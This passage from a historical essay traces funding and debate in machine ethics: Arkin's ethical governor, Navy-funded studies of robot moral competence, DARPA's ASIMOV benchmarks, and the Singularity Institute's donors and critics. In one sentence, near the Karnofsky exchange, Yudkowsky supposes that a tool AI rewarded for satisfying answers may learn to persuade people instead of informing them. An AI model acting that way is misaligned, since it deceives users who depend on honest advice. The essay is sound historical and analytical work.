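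In a press report, CounterVortex's *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"*, Arkin said that Sharkey was right to be concerned. His main reply to critics was that human soldiers already kill civilians unlawfully, and that a machine need not be perfect to do better. He cited a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating non-combatants. In the same survey, 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

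He also pointed out that soldiers have a reason to shoot when unsure, because they may die if they hesitate. A robot can wait or move closer for a better look, because losing it costs only money. This seems to me his best argument, though it supports cautious programming more than autonomy, since a remote operator is in no danger either.

Arkin also argued that lethal autonomy was inevitable and already existed in cruise missiles and some naval defence guns. But he conceded that an international treaty, which Sharkey wanted, could prevent it. Arkin preferred a moratorium to a ban. He would have limited the robots to special missions such as clearing rooms or guarding a border zone, always alongside soldiers and never in counterinsurgency, where civilians are hardest to avoid. His own list of reasons against autonomy included the risk of the military "co-opting" the effort for justification,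 which is close to Fleischman's charge.

The two sides later moved a little closer. Sparrow argued in *Robots and Respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, although he still found something wrong with it. Arkin made more modest claims about his machines. *Seeking the ethical robot* (McNally, 2014) reports that he told Army researchers in 2014, "I don't know how to program a robot to be good," but said he did know how to build in constraints that would make it refuse some orders.

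### What the Army did with the result

No public account describes the Army putting the governor on a robot. When Communications of the ACM asked whether the Defense Department would use it, Arkin said that researchers hand in a project and get "little or no feedback". He was somewhat encouraged that the department kept talking to him.

Arkin briefed an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots on the work in April 2009, and had spoken about it earlier at an Army vehicle research centre and a Navy weapons laboratory. Outside the military, Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, recommended Arkin's first technical report on the design as fascinating and reprinted its conclusion, where Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary".

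The clearest official response, from a Defense Science Board task force in 2012, was unfavourable. The task force cited Arkin's work, according to Sharkey, and warned that treating unmanned systems as moral reasoners "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement". Heather Roff, writing in HuffPost, concluded that the Defense Department did not appear to endorse ethical governors. The task force's criticism applies more to Arkin's talk of an artificial conscience than to his program, which consists largely of rules of engagement.

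The Army Research Laboratory invited Arkin to speak in September 2014. Researchers there called the talk thought-provoking, but McNally, who covered it for the Army, mentioned no plan to use the system. That summer Arkin had listed the military's reasons for wanting robots: to need fewer soldiers, fight over larger areas, strike from further away and lose fewer of its own people. He noted that reducing ethical violations "does not yet appear anywhere". The Army spent little on the project and made little visible use of it, which counts somewhat against the idea that it was buying a smoke-screen.

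By 2014 NSF was paying Arkin to adapt his ethical architecture to health care for people with Parkinson's disease, and the Office of Naval Research had become one of his main military funders.

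## The Navy's money for robot ethics and moral competence, 2007 onwards

While the Army was paying Arkin to build his governor, the Office of Naval Research (ONR) was paying three academics in California to study the ethics of such machines. In 2014, ONR gave a group of universities $7.5 million to work out how a robot could have "moral competence". That is about 25 times Arkin's award and 68 times the first Hartford grant.

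### The Cal Poly report

The first study came from California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly). Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) asked in *Autonomous Military Robotics* what could go wrong with robots that fight without human control, who would be responsible, and how engineers should program them to behave. ONR paid for the work through two awards, N00014-07-1-1152 and N00014-08-1-1209. Bekey had founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California, and Lin directed Cal Poly's research group on ethics and new technology.

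*Autonomous Military Robotics: Risk, Ethics, and Design* was intended "not to encumber research on autonomous military robotics" but to guide it responsibly. It noted that the Defense Department's plan for unmanned systems through 2032 did not contain the word "ethics". It warned of a possible public backlash like the one against genetically modified food, and said that facing the problems early would help to avoid it. It adopted Arkin's standard that a robot need not be perfect, only better than human soldiers at obeying the laws of war.

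So the study began from the assumption that the military would build these robots and that this was acceptable if it took enough care. That assumption suited the sponsor. Lin and his co-authors did discuss the case against building them. They considered a precautionary halt to research, for example, but decided most of the dangers were not imminent enough to justify one.

According to the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), the Cal Poly team retained three consultants: Colin Allen of Indiana University, Wendell Wallach of Yale and Peter Asaro of Rutgers. Allen and Wallach had just written *Moral Machines*, a book about how to build ethics into software. Lin and colleagues drew on it for much of their chapter on programming and credited them with many of the chapter's arguments. The Navy was therefore paying in part to apply existing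 ideas to military robots.

Asaro's contribution is harder to trace, but his criticism of military robots appears in the text. He had argued that robots would tempt political leaders into war because fewer of their own soldiers would die. Lin and his colleagues replied that a war needs a just cause and must be a last resort whatever weapons a country uses, and that the same objection would count against better armour and longer-range missiles. This reply seems too quick, because Asaro was predicting what leaders would do. Even if leaders ought to fight only as a last resort, they may go to war sooner when they expect to lose fewer soldiers.

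### Rules, learning, or both

Lin and colleagues borrowed Wallach and Allen's distinction between operational and functional morality. A robot has operational morality if its designers can foresee every situation it will meet and program the right response to each. If they can't, the robot needs functional morality, which is some ability to assess moral considerations for itself. A robot that carries supplies along a fenced road may need only an instruction to stop for people. A robot that has to choose its own route through a town under attack will probably meet situations that its instructions don't cover, however many it is given.

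The study compared three ways of giving a robot functional morality.

| Design | Source of the robot's ethics | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down | Designers choose rules or an ethical theory and write them into the program | Rules conflict, or lead to bad results in cases nobody foresaw |
| Bottom-up | The robot learns from experience, with rewards for good behaviour | Learning works best with one clear goal, and the robot may be unable to explain its choices |
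| Hybrid | The robot learns within a few fixed rules | Engineers did not yet know how to build a sophisticated one |

By this classification, Arkin's governor and Jeremy are both top-down designs. MedEthEx was already a modest hybrid, because it learned how to weigh duties that its designers had chosen.

Several of the objections to rules drew on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. A robot that could never injure a human would be useless as a weapon. A robot that sees a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier would need to know a lot about medicine and human intentions to tell whether to intervene. A criminal could also divide a murder among several robots, so that one places the dynamite, another attaches the cord and a third lights it, and none knows it is helping to kill somebody.

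A utilitarian robot may also fail to finish its calculations in time. It may violate people's rights, as the Hartford team had objected, for instance by executing an innocent person to prevent a riot.

The authors preferred a hybrid based on virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle and concerns the kind of character a person should have. People acquire virtues through practice, much as a neural network learns patterns from many examples. Virtues also vary with a person's role, so a robot could learn a soldier's virtues without learning an auditor's. The ideal military robot would be "fierce towards its enemies, helpful to its allies", and able to tell them apart.

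They considered what they called friendliness theory, the idea of making a machine basically altruistic and letting it learn how to act on that altruism. This was close to the "friendly AI" that the Singularity Institute was promoting at the time. They rejected the idea because the military wants its robots to kill some people.

The authors accepted that nobody could build a virtuous robot in 2008. For the time being they recommended programming robots with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, as Arkin was already doing. They argued that engineers would then not have to choose between moral theories, and that what is legal in war is reasonably close to what is right. They also set aside moral disagreement between cultures because the US military's own code would be the standard for its robots anyway, an answer they would have been less likely to give a civilian sponsor.

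The most useful recommendations did not depend on any theory of ethics. Lin and colleagues, like Sharkey, thought that telling fighters from civilians was an unsolved problem and among the most urgent. To limit the harm in the meantime, they suggested that a commander could confine lethal robots to an area that contains only enemies. Designers could build robots that attack only weapons and other machines, carry non-lethal weapons, or do not defend themselves and so have less reason to shoot quickly. They also called for long testing, clearer legal responsibility and more openness about secret military programmes.

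Finally, Lin and colleagues addressed Sharkey's worry that the military might use research like theirs as cover. They answered that outsiders would easily notice this, and that one could judge an organisation's commitment by how much it spends on such research. They admitted that by the time anybody noticed, it could be too late for the people harmed. ONR's spending grew considerably in the next six years, and so, by their test, did its commitment. But the test is poor, since an organisation that only wanted cover would also have a reason to pay for the research.

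### A call for research on moral cognition

ONR's next large investment probably began with its fiscal year 2013 solicitation for the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Defense Department programme that funds teams from several disciplines, often at several universities. The solicitation, a *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)*, listed 23 topics that the Army, Navy and Air Force research offices wanted to fund. Most were in physics, materials and engineering, but the last was "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition".

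Paul Bello, who ran ONR's cognitive science programme, was the "topic chief" for this subject. Applicants first sent a white paper of up to four pages, due in October 2012. Bello advised them informally on whether to write a full proposal, and could encourage a team to change its membership. A grant ran for three years, with an option for two more. ONR expected to spend an average of no more than $1.5 million a year over the five years on a project with no more than six professors. The research had to be basic and unclassified.

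Across the whole programme, 361 teams or individuals sent white papers for the fiscal 2014 round, the three offices selected 88 for detailed proposals, and 24 won awards, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD to Award $167 Million in Research Funding*.

Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, led the winning team on robot ethics. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Selmer Bringsjord, who headed the cognitive science department at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, led the team's other two groups. The institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) also lists two consultants, John Mikhail of Georgetown and Joshua Knobe of Yale, and names Bello as the programme officer.

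The award almost certainly came from the 2012 call or a repeat of it, because the subject, officer and $7.5 million total all match. The dates fit less well, since the Department of Defense (2013) announced 15 awards from the fiscal 2013 competition in May 2013, while Tufts University dates its award to 2014. ONR may have made the award late or advertised the topic again.

The plan that Tufts published for the project follows the call closely.

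| What the Navy asked for | What the team planned |
|---|---|
| Computer models of the mind that support everyday moral thinking | Moral reasoning within DIARC, an existing software architecture for robots |
| Research on how emotions influence moral judgement | Research on how emotions affect moral perception, action and communication |
| Explanations that refer to moral norms | Arguments, in English, that justify the robot's decisions to people |
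| Evidence on whether people trust systems that explain themselves more than strict rule-followers | Experiments on whether people trust the robot's judgements and find its explanations convincing |
| A demonstration, perhaps of damage control on a ship or the evacuation of casualties | Demonstrations of robots acting ethically when goals and values conflict |

A winning proposal naturally resembles the call it answers, but the team also made some changes. It wrote of moral "competence" instead of "cognition", which put more weight on what a robot does and how it talks to people. It gave a large part to formal logic, which the call had mentioned only in passing. It gave much less prominence to the call's question of whether people would trust a machine more if it reproduced some of the variation in human moral judgement.

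### Bello's aims

The Navy's call began roughly where Arkin's work had stopped, asking for moral reasoning that would help when the rules of war do not "determine a unique course of action". In *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, a set of conference slides, Bello described earlier attempts to write rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict into software as "point solutions" that lacked common sense. This description fits Arkin's governor, which could decide whether a particular bomb was permissible but not what to do about a wounded man. Bello was also, in effect, disagreeing with the Cal Poly authors, who had recommended the law as a temporary substitute for ethics.

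Bello's slides describe the research as a direct response to a "newly issued" Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons. But the department issued the directive in November 2012, about six weeks after the deadline for white papers, so it could not have prompted the call. Bello may have known the directive was coming, or he may have used it to justify a programme he already wanted.

Bello was closer to the research than Glinert had been to the work at Hartford. Bringsjord's RAIR Lab at Rensselaer lists two 2015 papers that Bello wrote with members of the group, one about consciousness and control in moral robots and the other about how a machine decides what is relevant in a sentence. It isn't clear whether he still oversaw the award then. His slides also include a diagram of how people assign blame, which he credited to Malle. Bello evidently chose people whose work he understood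 well, and perhaps wrote the call with some of them in mind.

Most of the team was interested in the subject before the Navy funded them. Malle already had a theory of blame when the grant was new. Bringsjord's group was ready to demonstrate its first moral robots at a conference in May 2014, the month Rensselaer announced the award. The money probably changed the scale of their work and brought the three groups together more than it changed their interests.

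### Medics, earthquakes and the battlefield

The universities described the project's purpose differently. Rensselaer's main example was a robot medic carrying urgent medicine to a field hospital when it meets a Marine with a broken thigh. The robot has to decide whether to stop. If it does, it finds that the man may bleed to death unless it pulls his leg straight, which will hurt him badly. Bringsjord argued that no finite set of rules could anticipate "every possible scenario in the world of war".

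Malle used only civilian examples in an interview with Brown University. He asked whether a rescue robot should go first to a child or an older adult crying under earthquake rubble. He also asked whether a self-driving car should stop its drunk owner from taking the wheel when the owner's child is having a seizure and needs a hospital.

Both accounts agree with Bello's public statements. He listed disaster relief, search and rescue, surveillance and medicine as uses of moral reasoning, and said the military had no foreseeable plan to remove humans from decisions about lethal force. He was more guarded in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (Tucker, 2014), where he said that most of the uses would be outside combat, but that "we can't take the idea of in-theater robots completely off the table".

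Sharkey told Tucker that scheduling help for wounded soldiers was a good example, but that he would find it "deeply troubling" if the military extended such a system to weapons. He also doubted that a machine with no understanding of suffering could be moral, since it would only follow its designer's idea of ethics. His concern about weapons does not depend on that doubt. A robot medic could be useful without being a moral agent, and a method for choosing between two patients might still help somebody build a weapon. Tucker pointed out that the Defense Department could change its policy on autonomous weapons without asking Congress.

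### What moral competence involves

Scheutz defined moral competence roughly as the ability to "learn, reason with, act upon, and talk about" the laws and conventions on which people tend to agree. Malle divided it into four abilities:

- knowing the norms of the community one lives in
- guiding one's own behaviour by those norms
- noticing and judging other people's violations of them
- having the words to discuss violations, for instance to justify an action or apologise for it

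In another of Malle's examples, a hospital robot has a cancer patient who begs for more morphine while the doctor is out of reach. The robot needs to know that relieving pain matters and that a doctor normally approves the dose, and it has to take both norms into account when choosing what to do. If a nurse has already given an unauthorised dose, the robot should recognise the breach, but also that the nurse may have had a good reason. Afterwards, it must be able to tell the doctor why it gave or withheld the drug. The Hartford programs and the governor dealt mainly with one of these abilities, choosing an action.

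Malle thought all this would take a network of processes for perception, learning, decisions and communication, rather than a single formula. He called it a "grave mistake" to look for one moral module in either a brain or a robot.

Bringsjord's group planned the reasoning in layers. The lowest would check very quickly for anything ethically important, using methods inspired by Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* If it found something, the robot would turn to slower layers. The first of these would combine deduction with analogy, and those above it would use richer logics that can express what somebody believes or is obliged to do. In the medic's case, the fast check would pick out the injured Marine, and the slower layers would compare his needs with the order to deliver the medicine.

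### Two injured soldiers and one health pack

The Rensselaer group tested some of this in PAGI World, a two-dimensional simulation it had developed. In one test, a robot is obliged to give a health pack to every injured soldier, but it finds two injured soldiers and has only one pack. A program that must meet every obligation has no acceptable action, and may do nothing while both soldiers die. Other researchers had recently demonstrated a similar failure in a very simple "ethical" robot, which could not decide which of two people to save and saved neither.

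Bringsjord's robot used a logic called the Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus, where "deontic" means concerned with obligation. The robot first inferred that it could not meet both obligations in the ordinary way. It then searched for an unusual solution that would satisfy both well enough, such as dividing the pack in half. If it found none, it had to choose one soldier.

This is better than freezing, and better than a rule that picks the nearer soldier even if the pack can be split. But the test was small. The hard part of a real emergency is knowing which wounds half a pack is enough to treat, and a simple simulated world contains very little of that knowledge.

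Another demonstration dealt with *akrasia*, Greek for acting against one's own better judgement. One robot gave in to a desire for revenge, while a second, which used the group's logic, resisted. In a military version, a robot has captured an enemy soldier and must not hurt him even though it "wants" to. It has to work out that hurting him would go against its own judgement. Engineers could avoid the problem by not building a robot that wants revenge. Perhaps the work will matter more for understanding people, or for machines that acquire unwanted goals by learning.

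The project also produced a robot that passed what its makers called a test of self-consciousness, which came from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The experimenters told three robots that two of them had received a "dumbing pill", which left them unable to speak, and that the third had received a placebo. They then asked each robot which pill it had received. Two stayed silent. The third said "I don't know", heard itself speak, and concluded that it must have had the placebo. To do this, the robot had to identify the voice as its own, which is a useful ability, though few people would call it consciousness.

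### Whom people blame

Malle and Scheutz wanted to know whether people hold robots to the same moral standards as humans. Tufts's list of the project's publications includes *Sacrifice one for the good of many?*, a 2015 paper by Malle, Scheutz and three others that won a best paper award at a conference on human–robot interaction. The list may include work ONR didn't pay for, since some of the papers date from 2011 and 2012, before ONR's award. But this paper addresses the project's central questions and appeared a year after the project began.

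The experiments used a form of the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway vehicle so that it kills one person instead of several. Scheutz and Malle designed a new version to compare people's views of a human and a robot directly. In it, four people will die if the agent does nothing, and the agent can save them by sacrificing one. In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, the researchers asked whether each choice was permissible, whether it was wrong, and how much blame the agent deserved.

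Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one person to save the others, and blamed it more for failing to do so. They generally thought a human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

It is less certain how people compare a robot's own two choices. On one reading of the 2015 results, participants blamed the robot about equally whichever it chose. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz reported three further studies that supported a stronger pattern, in which people blame a robot more for doing nothing than for making the sacrifice, but blame a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing. When the one person's death was the means of saving the others, however, participants condemned the sacrifice more than inaction for both humans and robots.

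Scheutz and Malle suggested that such findings could inform the requirements for robots with the power to take or save lives, so that people would find the robots' actions as acceptable as possible. This makes public opinion a third answer to whose ethics a machine should follow, after the Hartford team's ethicists and Arkin's treaties and military orders. Its advantage is that it comes from the people robots affect. But these experiments show that it shifts with the wording of a story, and an action most people accept may still be wrong.

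The research later moved from the medics and rescue robots of 2014 closer to weapons. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2017) studied how people judge humans and machines that must decide whether to carry out a lethal military strike. It found that people are less ready to see a machine as part of a social structure, and so justify its decisions differently. For instance, people can take a human pilot's place in a chain of command into account when they assign blame. The study examined people's opinions and did not help drones choose targets.

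Other papers on the list are less closely connected with moral reasoning. One of Scheutz's prizes was for a system that learns new objects and actions from a single spoken instruction, and another paper is about how machines should handle interruptions in conversation. This work fits the plan, since a robot must be able to talk and take instructions if it is to discuss its decisions, but it also suggests that the grant supported a good deal of ordinary robotics. Gordon Briggs and Scheutz came closer to machine ethics with *"Sorry, I can't do that"*, a 2015 paper on how a robot could appropriately reject an instruction. By 2017 members of the Tufts group were also writing about "value alignment", a term more common in AI risk research, and asking whether alignment alone would keep systems accountable.

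### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has since taken up a different part of the problem with its programme Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). The programme aims to develop numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. It will not build weapons, autonomous systems or the algorithms that control them, according to DARPA (2024).

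The contractors are developing software that generates many variations of a scenario, ranging from easy to hard, so that testers can find the point at which a system begins to fail. For example, a weapon may have to decide whether to attack a tank. The decision is fairly easy in an empty desert, harder if there is a village nearby, harder again if some of the villagers may be helping the crew, and harder still if the tank is about to fire on a hospital. Arkin's team had tested its governor on a handful of scenarios that it wrote itself, so a large and independent set would be an improvement.

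DARPA awarded seven contracts, six to companies (CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, and Systems & Technology Research) and one to the University of New South Wales in Australia. Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* gives the New South Wales project's title as "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems" and its leader as Deane-Peter Baker. Some of the companies make weapons. By contrast, earlier military money for machine ethics had gone mainly to universities.

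T. J. Klausutis, the programme's manager, called it "wildly aspirational" and said that DARPA did not know whether the task was possible. A benchmark needs correct answers, but people disagree most about the cases that should score as hardest. Rewarding adherence to the commander's intent, which DARPA treats as a key part of the programme, could also be a problem, because a weapon may face its hardest ethical decision when the commander intends something wrong. An advisory group is helping DARPA with the ethical, legal and social questions. The agency says it intends to let anyone test and use the finished tools.

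## The Singularity Institute and its private donors, 2000–2012

Unlike most of the machine ethicists whom NSF, the Army and the Navy supported, Eliezer Yudkowsky held no university post when, aged 20, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The name refers to the "singularity", a moment when machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to predict. The institute relied largely on private gifts, and by 2010 one donor, the investor Peter Thiel, was providing between a third and a half of its income.

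### Ideas before money

At first the institute wanted to build a superhuman AI, not just study the dangers of one. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, from 2000 to 2006 it listed its main purpose on its tax filings as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" means having goals that are good for humanity. A self-improving AI would rewrite its own program to become more intelligent, then use the extra intelligence to rewrite it again.

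Yudkowsky had been publishing designs for a superintelligent machine since 1998, but he came to believe only between 2000 and 2003 that such a machine would not necessarily follow human morality. His concern with risk therefore developed partly after he founded the institute, but before any large outside donor appeared.

The institute began taking tax-deductible gifts in April 2001. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* carried Yudkowsky's announcement, in which he wrote that the institute was analysing self-improving AI and "goal architectures for benevolence". Ten days after it began accepting donations, the institute released a draft of "Creating Friendly AI", which described how to design an AI whose goals would stay benevolent while it improved itself. The institute published the full version in June.

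Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" followed in about May 2004. It proposed, roughly, that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. For example, a villager may ask for a dam without knowing that it will flood his neighbours. An AI that followed the proposal would consider what he would ask for if he knew.

Both papers predate Thiel's first large gift, in the winter of 2005–2006, so he cannot have steered Yudkowsky towards the ideas in them. Later donors chose to fund someone who already held these views. At least four of the major donors of 2013 first came across the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing in 2010.

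### Thiel's matching gifts

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave mostly by matching other people's donations. During a campaign, he or another large donor added a dollar for every dollar that others gave, up to a limit.

| Campaign | Matching donors | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Led by Thiel | $100,000 |
| From May 2007 | Thiel and others | $400,000 |
| To February 2010 | Several donors | $100,000 |
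| December 2010 | Thiel's foundation | $1,000 for each guest at an event |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | $125,000 |

Small gifts also mattered for a legal reason. An American public charity generally has to draw at least a third of its support from the public or the government, and only a small part of any very large gift counts towards that share. The institute was running short of public support during the last of these campaigns. Without more small donors, it would have had trouble accepting more from its large ones.

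The money came with few restrictions. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) describes the $400,000 campaign as support for a long-term research programme. The institute's own announcement, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), said more broadly that the money would help pay for expanding research, education and outreach. In 2010 donors could earmark a gift for a particular proposal, often an academic paper, or let the institute decide.

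Individual donors' totals are harder to establish than government grants, because a charity does not have to publish its donors' names with its tax return. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* puts the foundation's total at more than $1,627,000 and says that Thiel supplied half of the matching money in 2007, but it is a weak source for either figure.

Thiel may not have shared the institute's fears. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, heard him speak at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, and thought he disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while the institute expected advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky suggested that Thiel might be giving because he liked the conference or wanted more people to take an interest in ambitious technology.

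Thiel's other funding also suggests that he was backing unusual people and projects, of which AI risk was one. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* covers the December 2010 event, at which he offered to match donations to eight groups. They included the Seasteading Institute, which promotes settlements at sea, and the SENS Foundation, which works on ageing. About 200 people attended, so his offer could have cost him up to $200,000 for each group. When Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, left in 2012 to start a medical advice company, Thiel put $500,000 into it.

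Thiel's money probably affected what the institute did more than what it believed. He helped pay for the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University in May 2006, three months after he joined the institute's board of advisers. In September 2007, after the larger campaign had opened, the institute made Ben Goertzel its director of research. The following year it supported Goertzel's OpenCog, a project to build software with general intelligence. Thiel liked ambitious technology and may well have approved, but there is no sign that he asked the institute to support the project.

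### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, took more interest in the arguments. According to the institute's staff, he spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of its ideas. He became a donor after failing to find one.

GiveWell (2011) published an exchange in which Tallinn told Karnofsky why he supported the institute. He valued the Summit as a place to discuss these ideas. He also wanted the institute to develop tools for building advanced AI more safely, such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a system down if it began to behave abnormally. He admitted that such tools were hard to value so long before anyone might need them. The institute's first research workshop, in November 2012, was about logic, probability and self-reference instead, so Tallinn doesn't seem to have insisted on the tools.

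### What the institute spent by 2011

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellowship programme, with others present. They estimated that the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the last year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, later gave the institute's gross receipts for 2009 as $631,794. The institute was therefore spending more in one year than the first Hartford grant and Arkin's Army award had together provided over their full terms.

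| Staff | Approximate pay | Work in early 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | $80,000 a year | Turning his online essays on rationality into two books |
| Michael Vassar | $60,000 a year | Planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition |
| Amy Willey | $50,000 a year | Running operations |
| Anna Salamon | $36,000 a year | Trying, with Carl Shulman, to publish the institute's ideas in academic journals |
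| Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk | Room, board and $1,500 a month | Preparing work for a conference on general AI |
| Jasen Murray | Room, board and $1,500 a month | Running the fellowships |

The fellowships cost about $15,000 a month and brought people in to work with the staff for a few months. Murray said the programme had almost paid for itself in donations. The fellows were trying to model friendliness and formalise a theory of decision-making. One of the institute's main theoretical questions was how a system could keep rewriting its own program without changing its overall goal.

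Little of this work involved building an AI. The staff described it as groundwork and said a real project might cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team. When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would let them do more, they replied that they had no immediate plans for the money. Members of the institute later complained that Murray had represented the institute badly, but Karnofsky said that Vassar had arranged the meeting and that he and Willey had corrected the notes.

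Karnofsky told the staff that he accepted many of their most controversial premises, including that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, but doubted that they were the right team. He saw few achievements that outsiders would find impressive, such as patents, influential publications or products people would pay for. They answered that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for instance, had been creating a programming language called Flare before deciding that it was the wrong problem. They also feared that publishing useful AI techniques might help somebody else build a dangerous system first, which was a coherent reason for secrecy but left donors with little evidence for judging their work.

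### Karnofsky's objections to the arguments

In May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) explained on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded, why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. By then he thought that its organisation was weak and that its arguments were also wrong.

Karnofsky first supposed that the institute had designed an AI with a goal it believed to be Friendly, written a formal argument for this, and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The programmers might have specified the wrong values, specified the right ones incorrectly, or given the machine a flawed picture of the world. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice. He also argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that the institute would have no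 trial run.

He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, an idea he had discussed with Tallinn the year before. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them by distance and traffic, and displays the best. It doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called such a system a tool and contrasted it with an agent, which acts on its own conclusions:

- Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data.
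- A tool then explains the action and its likely results to the user.
- An agent carries the action out.

Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky expected that a very capable AI could run as a tool. People could then use it to help work out how to make an agent safe, and earlier theories of friendliness would be obsolete. He argued that the institute was promoting the more dangerous approach by concentrating on agents.

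Finally, he thought the institute's picture of the future was too specific, because its theory would matter only if AI advanced in a sudden jump, without weaker systems changing the problem first. He had told Tallinn that some of the institute's work was like designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. Both of his percentages were intuitions, and he admitted he had no tight argument for the first.

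### The replies on tool AI

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky's point about tools. Karnofsky had sketched a tool as a program that goes through every possible action, predicts the result, scores it by what the user wants and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky replied that no program could check every action, and that even a route planner has to use shortcuts. The sketch also assumed a machine that could understand what the user wants, predict the world, and explain its plans so that people can follow them, all of which were unsolved problems.

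Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would need much the same specialists as a safe agent, and he saw the institute's job as training and employing them. A tool might, for example, recommend a DNA sequence that it predicts will make a protein to cure cancer. Scientists may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to trust the machine. If the programmers tell it to choose only answers that people find satisfying, it may learn to persuade people instead of informing them.

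He also disputed that software normally just gives advice. Cars apply stability control without the driver's permission, and trading programs buy and sell shares far faster than anyone could approve. A system administrator commenting below *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that in his own work he would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

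Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, added that even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh might still build an agent. He also argued that Karnofsky's first objection had little force without the second, because building a Friendly AI with a 90 per cent chance of failure could still be the best option if every alternative were worse. He rejected the charge that the institute assumed a sudden jump, saying its case needed only three claims: machines will eventually do most tasks, they won't necessarily do what people like, and research now can improve the odds.

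Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser made the stronger argument about tools, since Karnofsky's distinction depends on people continuing to read and understand the advice, which becomes less likely as the advice improves. They answered his worry about feedback less well. Experts who can find flaws in a design on paper are useful, but he was asking how anyone would know that the experts had found them all.

### Objections to the organisation

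Karnofsky's criticisms of the institute itself were harsher, and Muehlhauser conceded much more.

| Karnofsky's criticism | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|
| Few impressive people had endorsed its specific views | Generally true, but the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements |
| It avoided tests of its own ability, such as making a commercial product | Products would distract from its mission, though it should test itself where it could |
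| Its staff believed, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational | They were more rational than most people, but had often overestimated how much |
| It spent most of its time on things other than AI or theory | It first had to attract the money and mathematicians for a research team |
| It lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, against a budget of $541,080 | Courts had ordered two former employees to repay it all, and financial controls were much better |

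The theft amounted to more than a fifth of the year's budget. Willey had discovered it in November 2009 while working as an intern, and the institute promoted her by the end of the year. By the time of Muehlhauser's reply, the institute had recovered only several thousand dollars.

On endorsements, Muehlhauser pointed out that the leading AI textbook now discussed Friendly AI but not machine ethics. The discussion was a fair sign that computer scientists had noticed the institute, but it was not an endorsement.

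### Tiny probabilities of vast benefits

Some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered because the future of humanity was so valuable that even a tiny chance of saving it justified a donation. On this reasoning, a donation's value is the probability of success multiplied by the size of the benefit, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any doubt about the charity.

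Karnofsky compared this to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an unimaginably large benefit in return. You don't believe him, but if the promised benefit is large enough, multiplying it by even a minute chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over your wallet.

He had debated the comparison in 2010 with the philosopher Nick Beckstead, in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). Beckstead noted that a voter in an American swing state has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody calls voting a mugging. He then imagined an effort with the same chance of cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point:

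1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

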